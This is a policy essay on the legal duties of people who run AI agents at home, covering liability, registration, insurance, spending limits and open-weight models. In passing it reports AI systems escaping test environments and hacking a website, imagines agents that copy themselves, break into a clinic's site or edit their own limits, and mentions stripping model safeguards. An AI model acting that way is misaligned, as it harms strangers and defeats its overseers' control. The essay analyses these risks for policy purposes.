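Chinault told New Hampshire legislators that "restrictions on computation often hurt small firms, startups, students, and researchers first". NetChoice warned of "de facto bans on vital technologies through sheer compliance burdens". Mullin (2026) makes a similar complaint in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calling it "practically impossible" to comply with a bill that would make AI developers identify and disclose the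 copyrighted works in their training data. That bill is about developers rather than people running agents at home, but it shows how a duty that sounds modest can require information nobody has.

The burden of compliance is a convincing argument against requiring audits and long documents, but a much weaker one against duties that software can carry out by default. A rule that owners must leave OpenClaw's control panel on its default setting, closed to the internet, would take them no time. A heavy burden is a reason to write easier rules for individuals, and a reason to have none only if no easier rule would help. The argument also applies almost as well to a self-employed plumber as to a hobbyist, so it doesn't justify drawing the line at personal use.

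### A check on model companies

Rašić's main concern is that when people use AI as a service, the company behind it decides what they may do. He reports that since June 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has switched to an older model whenever an automatic filter classes a message as cybersecurity-related. One developer ran into this while fixing a bug in their own password manager. Another, Armin Ronacher, asked an agent to download and compile PHP, a common programming language, and the filter blocked the request as "violative cyber content". Rašić says that in most of his examples the users were not breaking the company's policy.

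An open-weight model on the user's own hardware removes that dependence. Once someone has downloaded it, Rašić writes, "nobody can change its rules, take it away, or decide your work looks suspicious". He accepts that most people lack the hardware or the interest to run a large model. But even a minority with a real alternative gives companies some reason to treat their customers better.

He argues that companies use filters to police their users because governments, courts and the press hold them responsible for what those users do. If he is right, putting more duties on model companies would lead them to block more requests, including many harmless ones.

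The obvious objection is that fraudsters, like developers, would have a model that nobody can take away from them. The filters Rašić complains about are clumsy, but they stop some people who mean harm. When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there is no equivalent point at which to stop them.

This argument also does not fully support the exemption. Most owners of self-hosted agents rent their model from a company, and freeing them from government duties would not free them from the company's filters. Ronacher's request would still have failed. The continued legal right to publish, download and run open-weight models would help people in his position. A government could protect that right and still require the people who run agents on those models to secure them.

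## The case for holding everyone to the same duties

If people who run agents at home must secure them, the simplest approach is to give them the same legal duties as companies. Supporters of equal duties argue that an agent's danger depends on what it can do and what it can access. A copy of OpenClaw connected to a payment account can make the same mistake on a hobbyist's laptop as in an accountant's office.

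Supporters of equal duties also point to the person harmed. Suppose an agent sends details of a man's debts to everyone in its owner's address book. He loses the same privacy whether the owner is a collection agency or a neighbour helping with his paperwork. If only the agency had to test its agent first, his protection would depend on who owned the agent, which he cannot control.

An exemption might also encourage firms to route work through individuals. A marketing company that had to label and log its own agents could instead pay a few hundred people small rewards to have their home agents recommend its products. Under the EU's test, regular paid work would count as professional, but an authority would first have to find the payments. Liability law has a similar gap, since a company is generally liable for its employees' carelessness but not for that of independent contractors. Firms in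 the EU will have more reason to route work through individuals when the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

The argument about reach gives limited support for holding everyone to the same duties, though. Rules based on reach would treat a bank and a hobbyist alike only when their agents were equally powerful, which they rarely are.

### The same care without the same paperwork

Everyone can be held to the same standard of care without having to fill in the same forms. A Senate analysis from the California Legislature explains that, under the state's Civil Code, "every person" is responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The standard is no lower for hobbyists. English law doesn't lower it for beginners either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one and ruled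 that doing her best was no defence.

Ordinary care still requires different things in different circumstances. A hospital whose agent handles patient records should probably have somebody check its permissions regularly. A person whose agent books restaurants may only need to keep the control panel closed to the internet and approve each payment.

Much of a company's paperwork exists because different people choose, configure and use the agent. A written policy tells the staff what the managers decided, so someone living alone doesn't need one. Records matter in both cases because an injured stranger needs evidence. OpenClaw already keeps transcripts, so a duty not to delete them after a complaint would take the owner almost no effort to meet.

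### Who "accessed" Amazon

In August 2026 an American appeals court had to decide who is responsible, under hacking law, when an agent enters a website against the owner's wishes. The agent was the Assistant, an optional part of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser then contacts Amazon.

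Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. A string that revealed the agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse for its customers and put their data at risk.

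Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win, because a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, and issued a temporary order against Perplexity. The appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case.

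On August 4 the court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. He wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, he concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers either, and that "[i]t is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers".

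An earlier case had supported the opposite conclusion. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media contacts on one page, liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith noted that the judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power was the one accessing Facebook. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers accomplices to a federal crime for sending an agent shopping.

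The court judged only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether customers were authorised to bring an agent with them, or whether a company with more control over its agent could count as the one gaining entry. It also expressly did not rule on tort claims, which are civil claims for harm, such as negligence claims. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

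Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It also blocked Meta's Muse and showed Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents break the conditions those users had agreed to.

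### When an agent breaks in somewhere

Like Comet, OpenClaw contacts websites from a machine the user controls, and that fact decided the case. Under the court's reasoning, the owner is the person who accesses the site, and the model company is in Perplexity's position. Self-hosting may therefore expose an owner to more legal risk than using a hosted service, because a court might treat the hosting company as the one gaining entry if its own servers visit the website.

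Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, doubts that the location of the software can settle the matter for long, because agents are moving onto their makers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the company behind the agent would have the same right of entry as the user, unless the company used the visit for its own ends. A hobbyist with a self-hosted agent would be responsible under either test, since nobody else chose the task.

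Suppose the owner asks an agent to find an earlier appointment at a clinic, and the agent exploits a flaw in the booking site and copies other patients' records. In the court's view, the owner accessed the site. The owner also had no authority to see those records. But the CFAA also requires intent, and the owner only wanted an appointment.

AI companies faced the same problem in the summer of 2026. During a test, an OpenAI system escaped its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed a similar incident. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* reports a general consensus that neither company likely violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in. The clinic's patient would have the same defence.

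The defence has limits. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter other people's machines, even though he had not meant to damage them. An owner who tells an agent to get into an account by any means, or who sees it breaking in and lets it continue, would be in a similar position.

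Hacking law already applies to individuals and companies alike, and excuses both when an agent acts in ways they didn't expect. The remaining claims are mostly for breach of contract and negligence. Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling on the CFAA but ended up accepting a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn. Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use Comet, though Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest it had. Techdirt suspects that only fear of a public backlash keeps companies like Amazon from going after users.

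In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling. In comments on the same page, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, warned that people could accidentally run into serious legal trouble if they had to confirm permission for every service they visit. This is a problem for equal duties because a travel agency can have a lawyer read the terms of the 50 websites its agent uses, while a person whose agent visits 50 sites in an evening will not read any of their terms.

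### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm, so an owner sued for negligence can't argue that the agent did it on its own.

The word "used" covers private owners, and the section has no exception for personal use or small firms, so it applies to a parent running OpenClaw on a laptop as well as to OpenAI. Legislators seem to have had companies in mind, though. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author spoke of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm.

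Under AB 316, the clinic would still have to prove that the owner was careless and that this caused the harm. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also show that someone else was partly to blame, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The owner could no longer argue that the agent decided to do it, but could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected a request for an appointment to lead to a break-in.

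The second answer may well succeed today, but it will get weaker as more agent accidents make the news. An accident that surprised everyone in 2026 will be a known risk a few years later. A company with a security team will find it harder than a hobbyist to claim it didn't know the risk, so the same rule can produce different results for the two without an exemption.

### Why equal liability deters unequally

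Safety rules apply before harm occurs, and liability applies afterward. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard account of when each works better. It compares them on four points, with mixed results for agents run at home.

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the person running the risk, which makes sense if that person understands it best. An agent's owner knows what is in the inbox and why the agent needs it, but is unlikely to know the latest way of hijacking an agent. A regulator or model company probably knows more about that.
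- **Ability to pay.** The threat of damages is weak against someone who could not pay them. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Many individuals are in this position for any large loss.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** People do not sue when the loss is small or they can't find out who caused it. The programmer whom an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post did not at first know who ran it. A company is usually easier to find.
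- **Administrative cost.** A court deals only with the cases where something went wrong, but a regulator has to deal with everyone. This favours liability strongly when the owners are spread over perhaps a million homes.

An example shows how much the ability to pay matters. Suppose a firm and an individual each run an agent that could cost strangers $200,000, perhaps by sending confidential files to a thief. Without precautions, the chance is 2% a year, so the expected loss is $4,000 a year. Using a separate machine and checking it regularly would cost $1,500 a year, mostly the value of the time spent, and would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $1,000.

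The precautions cost $1,500 and prevent $3,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable person would take them. Assume that courts agree, that victims always sue, and that an owner who took the precautions owes nothing. The firm has $5 million, while the individual has $20,000 that a court could reach.

| Per year, unless stated | Firm | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Most the owner could pay after an accident | $200,000 | $20,000 |
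| Owner's expected damages without precautions | $4,000 | $400 |
| Cost of the precautions | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Cheaper choice for the owner | Take them | Skip them |
| Resulting expected loss to strangers, before any damages | $1,000 | $4,000 |

The individual and the institution face the same law, but the individual's agent is left four times as dangerous, and its victims would recover only a tenth of their losses. Under these assumptions, a person needs at least $75,000 that a court could seize before the precautions pay for themselves, because 2% of $75,000 is $1,500, which is what the precautions cost.

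The gap widens when individuals are less likely than firms to be sued successfully. If victims win suits against the firm 80% of the time and the individual 30% of the time, the firm's expected damages without precautions are $3,200 and the individual's are $120. The firm still takes precautions, but the individual has even less reason to.

### Insurance and other replies

The example makes individuals look more reckless than most are. People dread lawsuits for reasons other than the money, and most don't want to hurt a stranger. They also have selfish reasons to secure an agent that can read their bank statements.

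Equal liability can lead individuals to take basic precautions with agents they run at home, though not expensive ones. Suppose an owner could halve the risk by spending $50 worth of time each year on keeping the default settings and approving payments. The expected bill for damages would fall from $400 to $200, so the precautions would be worthwhile even for the individual with $20,000. For many personal agents, basic care may be enough.

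Institutions aren't always richer than individuals. A start-up organised as a limited company may have less money than a retired dentist, and its owners usually aren't liable for its debts. If the problem is operators who can't pay damages, an exemption for small firms is as hard to defend as one for hobbyists.

Insurance is the usual solution when operators cannot pay for the harm they cause. An insurer can afford to compensate the victim and can charge less to owners who take precautions, which gives owners a reason to prevent even losses they could not pay for themselves. Insurance helped make it tolerable to hold learner drivers to the same standard as experienced ones. In *Nettleship v Weston*, Lord Denning relied partly on drivers' compulsory insurance.

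However, voluntary insurance works badly for the people who most need it. In the example, a careless owner with $20,000 would pay at least $4,000 a year for full cover that saved them only $400 in expected damages. Few would buy it, which is one reason some people want to make it compulsory. A standard American homeowner's policy also leaves gaps, because it covers liability for bodily injury and property damage, and a leaked file or an emptied account may be neither. An insurer that cannot see how an owner has configured an agent also has to charge careful and careless owners much the same, which removes the reward for care.

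### Stricter duties for people on their own

One version of the argument is that individuals should face stricter rules than companies. At a company, one employee may set up the agent while another checks its permissions and a third notices odd behavior. At home, these jobs all fall to one person, who may not do them and may never open the transcripts. Liability also has little effect on someone with few assets. It can therefore seem reasonable to require a private owner to take a test or accept a spending limit, even if a company would not have to.

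The summer's escapes count against this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic have far more security expertise than an ordinary company and their agents still got out. But supervision did help afterwards. Anthropic found its own incident by looking back after OpenAI's became public, which a hobbyist would be much less likely to do.

That difference justifies giving strangers some help to find a private agent's owner and get the agent stopped. It's a weaker reason for demanding more of individuals before they start, since most household agents reach fewer people than a company's. Stricter rules for individuals would also be easy to dodge, because anyone could register a limited company for a small fee and run the same agent on the same laptop, with no more supervision and less personal liability.

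## The case for permission with conditions

A compromise between full exemption and equal duties is to let people run agents at home if they meet a few conditions. The law would require some mix of registration, an identifier that the agent shows to websites, a short test, insurance, and a limit on what the agent can do without further approval. Private owners would not have to produce audits or risk assessments.

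A woman might run OpenClaw on her laptop to sort email, book train tickets and order groceries. The conditions differ a lot in how much they would burden her and how much they would protect anyone else, though each sounds modest.

### Registering the agent

Registration mainly helps people who want to sue. A lawsuit needs a defendant with a name and an address, and an agent has neither. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) points out that the law already solved this problem for companies by making them file the name and address of someone who will accept court papers. A customer with a complaint therefore doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents active in markets need identification that is equally "public, durable, and traceable".

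Under Hadfield's proposal, agents would have to register, and anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration. If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and shops and banks would have to turn it away. She calls this a form of "off-switch". She leaves open whether the user, the model's developer or eventually the agent itself should pay for harm, since a victim needs a register whoever pays. She also thinks the register must be public, because a private scheme binds only its members, and the person harmed may not be a member.

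Estonia has drafted something similar for private individuals. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), an "agent code" linked to a person in a shared register would let authorities check whom an agent acts for. The current draft starts with individuals only, at one agent each, while an earlier plan included companies and allowed several agents per person.

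Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and warned that the plan could be dangerous. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, said that an agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign, comparable to a national ID card. He has a point, because a number alone is easy to copy. A fraudster's agent could give the laptop owner's code, and the complaints would go to her.

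### What there is to register

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

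Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity means working out which collection of software counts as one agent with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They give six reasons why this is hard:

- Seventeen copies working on one job could be one agent or seventeen.
- Models from different companies can work together.
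- An agent's model, instructions and memory can change one at a time until nothing of the original is left.
- Some copies exist only for the length of a task.
- When an agent splits, it is unclear which copy is the original.
- Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internals, and similar behaviour can come from different goals.

Most of these problems arise with an ordinary OpenClaw installation too. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that an identifier can refer to: the trained model, the agent as configured, the running program, and the authority a person has given it. Thousands of OpenClaw users share the same model. The owner can edit the configuration, which is stored in text files, and the running program ends whenever she restarts her laptop. The authority she gives the agent is the only stable part, so it is the sensible thing to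 register. The entry would record that she is responsible for whatever acts under a certain digital key, whichever model it uses.

That gives thin identity, which is probably enough for most home agents. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough in general, because owners may be abroad, unable to pay, or careful but unable to prevent the harm. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate.

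The laptop owner might put $500 into an A-corp for her agent to spend. If the agent then cost a stranger $20,000 and she was not personally at fault, the stranger could recover only $500. The plan would need to set a minimum amount of capital or insurance for households.

### An identifier for websites

A personal agent often logs in as its owner, so the website can identify only the owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation, in which the site can identify both the person and the agent.

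South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how this could work with existing login technology. For a train ticket, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which vouches for who she is.
2. She registers the agent there and sets up an ID token for it, a small digital file with its details.
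3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to both identities and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The train company's website checks the tokens before it sells the agent a ticket.

The train company can now verify that its customer is an AI agent, identify the person it represents, and confirm that this person has authorised the purchase. South and colleagues say the method is feasible for self-hosted agents, though their example is an organisation with its own identity system. Otsuka and colleagues report that even among organisations, only 21.9% treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys.

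Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. An agent hijacked by hidden text on a web page will still present a genuine credential. A copied agent could too, unless the credential's key is tied to particular hardware, such as a chip in the owner's laptop.

Cancelling a token is also difficult. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, because an agent may already have passed some of its authority to helper agents whose tokens work without contacting the issuer. He suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that a late cancellation does less damage.

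An identifier therefore works like a car's number plate. It helps a victim find the owner afterwards but says nothing about the brakes.

### A competence test

A short test could require owners to show that they can keep the control panel closed to the internet, give the agent separate accounts, recognise signs of a hijacking and shut the agent down. Governments already test radio amateurs before letting them transmit.

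If a million owners each spent five hours studying for and taking even a short test, that would total five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. What they learned would also go out of date quickly, as attackers find new tricks and the software changes. Reddit posts about OpenClaw suggest that many users already know the risks and struggle more with supervising their agents, which a single test does little to improve. If the test were online, an agent could also take it for its owner.

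Safe default settings would achieve more with less burden, because they also protect people who learn nothing. A test makes more sense for someone who wants to switch those defaults off.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could also require the owner to carry insurance, which few people with little money would buy voluntarily. An insurer could issue a certificate linked to the agent's registration, which would lapse if the owner stopped paying for the insurance. Hadfield discusses insurance only for a future in which agents are legal persons and would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them. But the same reasoning applies at least as well to a private owner with few savings.

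The cost of insurance depends on how often agents cause large losses, which nobody knows. Cover for a $200,000 accident would cost at least $4,000 a year if the yearly chance of one were 2%, but could cost as little as $20 if the chance were 1 in 10,000. Without a reliable count of agents or accidents, insurers would have to guess the risk, and would probably overestimate it or exclude the worst risks from cover.

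Some owners would ignore an insurance requirement. About one in seven American drivers is uninsured, even though nearly every state requires coverage and police can stop cars. An insurer might also want to inspect the agent's settings and records before setting a price, which would give an outsider access to the owner's private files. For now, compulsory insurance is easier to justify for agents that handle large sums than for every home agent.

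### A limit on what the agent can do

The law could instead leave low-powered agents alone. Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes licensing only agents that spend money, move assets or sign contracts. An organisation modelled on Visa would check the owner's identity and issue the licence, and an airline would have to confirm that the licence was valid before selling the agent a ticket. The owner would be responsible for a wrong booking. If somebody hacked the agent, the licensing body would shut it down and handle the fraud.

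The limit could also rise in steps. An owner might need no approval for purchases under $100, up to a total of $300 a month, but have to register and insure an agent that spends more. Arbel and colleagues would record such limits in a public registry, so that a purchase above the limit would fail, like a card payment over the credit limit.

A limit works best when the agent can't change it, and an agent that can run commands might edit its own settings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate custodian holds the passwords. The agent sends the custodian a request, and the custodian carries it out if the owner has permitted it, so the agent never sees the password.

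*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system to stop an agent from exceeding its spending limit when it places several orders at once. Suppose an agent has spent $250 of its $300 limit and places two $40 orders at the same moment. Either order alone would fit within the limit, but both together would exceed it. The system sets aside $40 for the first order before checking the second, which it then refuses. A prepaid card already gives a private owner much of the same protection, without a new law.

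Spending limits don't prevent harm that costs no money, such as an agent publishing an insulting blog post or sending a stranger's medical details to the wrong person. A cap on messages to strangers would help a little, but a single message can do this kind of harm.

### Privacy and control of the system

South and colleagues warn that an identity provider such as Google could track an agent from site to site and build a profile of its owner. If the agent looked up divorce lawyers, a cancer clinic and a smaller flat, the profile would reveal a good deal about the owner. A national register would also be worth stealing, because it would list people whose computers hold working access to their accounts.

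Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to a payment card system. The shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legally compelled to disclose it. South and colleagues mention a further safeguard, using a different pseudonym on each site. These measures protect the owner from shops, but much less from whoever keeps the registry or from a government that can demand its records.

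Traceability may be acceptable for grocery purchases, but it is harder to defend for speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law that made every agent-written political post traceable would probably face a similar challenge.

Large companies could also end up deciding whose agents count as trustworthy. *Provable Authority* lists agent payment systems from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. South describes another system, Web Bot Auth, as a "passport for agents". It adds a digital signature to an agent's web requests to show which platform is behind the agent. A website has some reason to trust a signature from OpenAI, but it would have no reason to trust a key that a hobbyist made at home. South warns of a two-tier web in which recognised agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions.

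A draft bill from US Senator Mark Warner shows how this could happen by accident. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes the bill's aim as a federal registry of trusted agents. According to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), approved independent bodies would vet agent providers, and each agent would have to be linked to its human operator. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly users would have to let those users choose at least one compliant provider, which would open the platforms to some competition. But someone running OpenClaw at home would benefit only if they or the software's makers could pass the vetting.

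An identifier also makes an agent easier to block. Amazon has turned away Meta's Muse, so an owner who identifies her agent may get worse service than one who doesn't. A duty to identify agents would be fairer if it came with a rule that large sites can't refuse an identified agent without good reason.

Identity systems don't have to favour big firms. The non-profit Let's Encrypt gives free security certificates to anyone who can show they control a website. However, checking that someone controls a website costs much less than checking who they are, so a free register of agent owners would probably need public money.

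### Can services refuse unidentified agents?

The people most likely to cause serious harm are the least likely to register. A fraudster can run an open-weight model at home and ignore every condition. Supporters reply that nobody needs to search homes for unregistered agents, because services can refuse to deal with them. An unregistered agent could still sort files on its owner's laptop, but it couldn't buy anything, borrow money or sign a contract.

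This is a good answer for payments, because banks and card companies already have to verify their customers' identities, and regulators can fine them if they don't. Other services can refuse an agent only if they recognise it as one. South writes that when an agent operates an ordinary browser, its actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's. To keep such agents out, a site would have to make all its visitors prove that they are human. Arbel and colleagues say their plan puts no new identification burden on people acting for themselves, but such checks would make that promise hard to keep.

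They also explain why voluntary refusal would not be enough. An accident victim never chose to deal with the agent, and a dishonest agent can present false credentials. Some services, such as markets for illegal goods, prefer not to know who is buying. Others would rather not ask because checks cost money and put customers off.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore make checks compulsory and might hold services that skip them jointly liable for the harm. This would pressure lazy businesses to run the checks. It would do little to protect a person from an agent that floods their inbox, or a clinic from an agent that breaks into its booking site, because neither agent has to show a credential.

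They also offer a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, which suits households better. The laptop owner could sort email and draft letters without registering. If she wanted the agent to spend more than a small amount, she would link it to her identity, and the payment company would check the link. Fraudsters could still use stolen identities, so the requirement would most reliably reach honest owners whose agents make expensive mistakes. People who lost money through those mistakes would at least know whom to ask for it.

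## The case for regulating suppliers instead of users

A government could regulate only the businesses that owners depend on, instead of registering the owners. This fourth position relies on control points, which are places in the supply chain where a rule can reach many users through a few firms.

A company that sells access to a model has security staff, can usually pay damages, and can fix a fault for all its customers at once. Few private owners have any of these advantages. Economists call whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that firms providing access to models may often fit that description.

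Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, takes a milder view in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. He compares AI to cars, where manufacturers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. He would put most duties on suppliers but keep users responsible for deliberate misuse.

### Five control points

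Model companies are the strongest control point today because programs like OpenClaw send them nearly every request (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026, *OpenJarvis*). A rule could require these companies to verify their customers, watch for abuse, suspend accounts and forward strangers' complaints to the agent's owner.

Stout points out that these companies can see how customers open accounts, pay and use the service. But his own example shows how hard abuse is to spot. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, as many requests as an OpenClaw agent running every half hour would make in two weeks. Accidents are even harder to spot, because an email to the wrong person looks much like one to the right person. The rule would also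 miss anyone who runs a model at home or buys from a foreign company that ignores it.

Regulators could require developers of agent software to ship safe defaults, such as a control panel closed to the internet, human approval for payments, and a record of what the agent did. This would protect owners who never open the settings, but it would not cover people who change them, run an old version or write their own agent. Anyone can also remove a safeguard from public code and publish the modified version.

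Regulators could require skill marketplaces to scan uploads for malicious code, verify who wrote them, and warn everyone who installed a skill that turned out to be harmful. Scanning works fairly well for known malware but less well for plain-language instructions, whose effects vary from one run to the next. It would also miss skills that agent owners write themselves or get from a friend.

**Server hosts** rent out the machines on which some owners run their agents. Regulators could require hosts to check for exposed control panels and disconnect any server that attacks other people. The rule would not reach agents on home computers, and owners could avoid it by moving to a host in another country.

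Payment firms already have to verify their customers' identities. Regulators could also require them to offer cards with spending limits for agents and to freeze a card quickly when an agent misbehaves. These measures wouldn't stop harm that involves no payment, and a firm may be unable to tell whether an agent or its owner is using the owner's ordinary card. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy the model reseller OpenRouter. One company could then control both an agent's model and its payments, which would make enforcement easier but also give that company a lot of power over its customers.

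### Agents that need no model company

Someone with an open-weight model, a home computer and their own copy of the agent's code can avoid most of these control points. How much this matters depends on how good a model a home computer can run.

The best open-weight models of any size are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a common index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

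Models that fit on home hardware are further behind. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. In a September 2026 comparison by Mozilla, the best model that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below. Some graphics processors cost much more than a gaming card, so the gap for a typical home is probably wider than 23 points.

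Home models are improving quickly, though. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a top-end MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on an earlier version of the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with the same memory limit. The scores are for full-size models, and the compressed copies people run at home do slightly worse.

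General tests may also understate how hard it is to run an agent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a small local model, Qwen3.5-9B, and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Accuracy on personal-assistant tasks fell by 25 to 39 percentage points, partly because the agent's prompts and tool descriptions suited the larger model. They then had a large cloud model study the failures and propose changes to the whole setup, and kept only the changes that passed tests on fresh examples. The resulting setups ran entirely on the user's device, matched or beat the cloud models on four of eight benchmarks, and came within 3.2 points of the best one on average. Owners can share these setups, so most wouldn't have to do the tuning themselves.

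Reliability is another problem. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes using local models in his software business. They earned back the cost of his graphics card within months, but he still doesn't trust the models to run unsupervised. They get stuck in loops and make things up, especially when he compresses them to fit consumer hardware. Strict rules for model companies could therefore cause some accidents by pushing careful owners towards weaker local models.

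Duties on model companies would cover most household agents today, but they would only delay someone determined to avoid them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model is about half a year behind closed ones at cybersecurity tasks, though it may be too large for a home computer. Criminals may also mind less than other users if a model fails half the time.

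### The dispute over open weights

Governments could try to close this gap by stopping developers from publishing dangerous models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a ban on all open weights a terrible idea. But he would require every highly capable model to pass a safety review, whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights, and would ban those that fail. His examples include Kimi K3, an open-weight model that escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

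The usual objection is that a review achieves little when users can remove a model's safeguards. In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma put the cost at under $200. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by training them further. That's true, but the company behind a closed model can refuse the extra training or suspend the customer, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

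Critics also say that a ban would stop only people who obey it, because copies of a model spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people need a site such as Hugging Face to download a model or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach both. For models abroad, he would seek cooperation with China.

His answer works better for large models than for the ones people run at home. A model too big for a home computer has to run on a rented server, so a government can still cut it off after release. But Qwen3.6 27B, one of the best models in the laptop comparison, takes up only 15 GB when compressed. It fits on a cheap memory stick, and its owner can run it without a cloud company.

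American law would also make a ban difficult. Stout notes that sanctions on a Chinese developer would not stop an American from downloading its model, and that export rules generally exclude freely published software. A president might instead use the emergency powers law, but it exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout also thinks open models are needed for defence, because billions of devices need protection from phishing and other attacks, and a $200-a-month subscription can't provide it.

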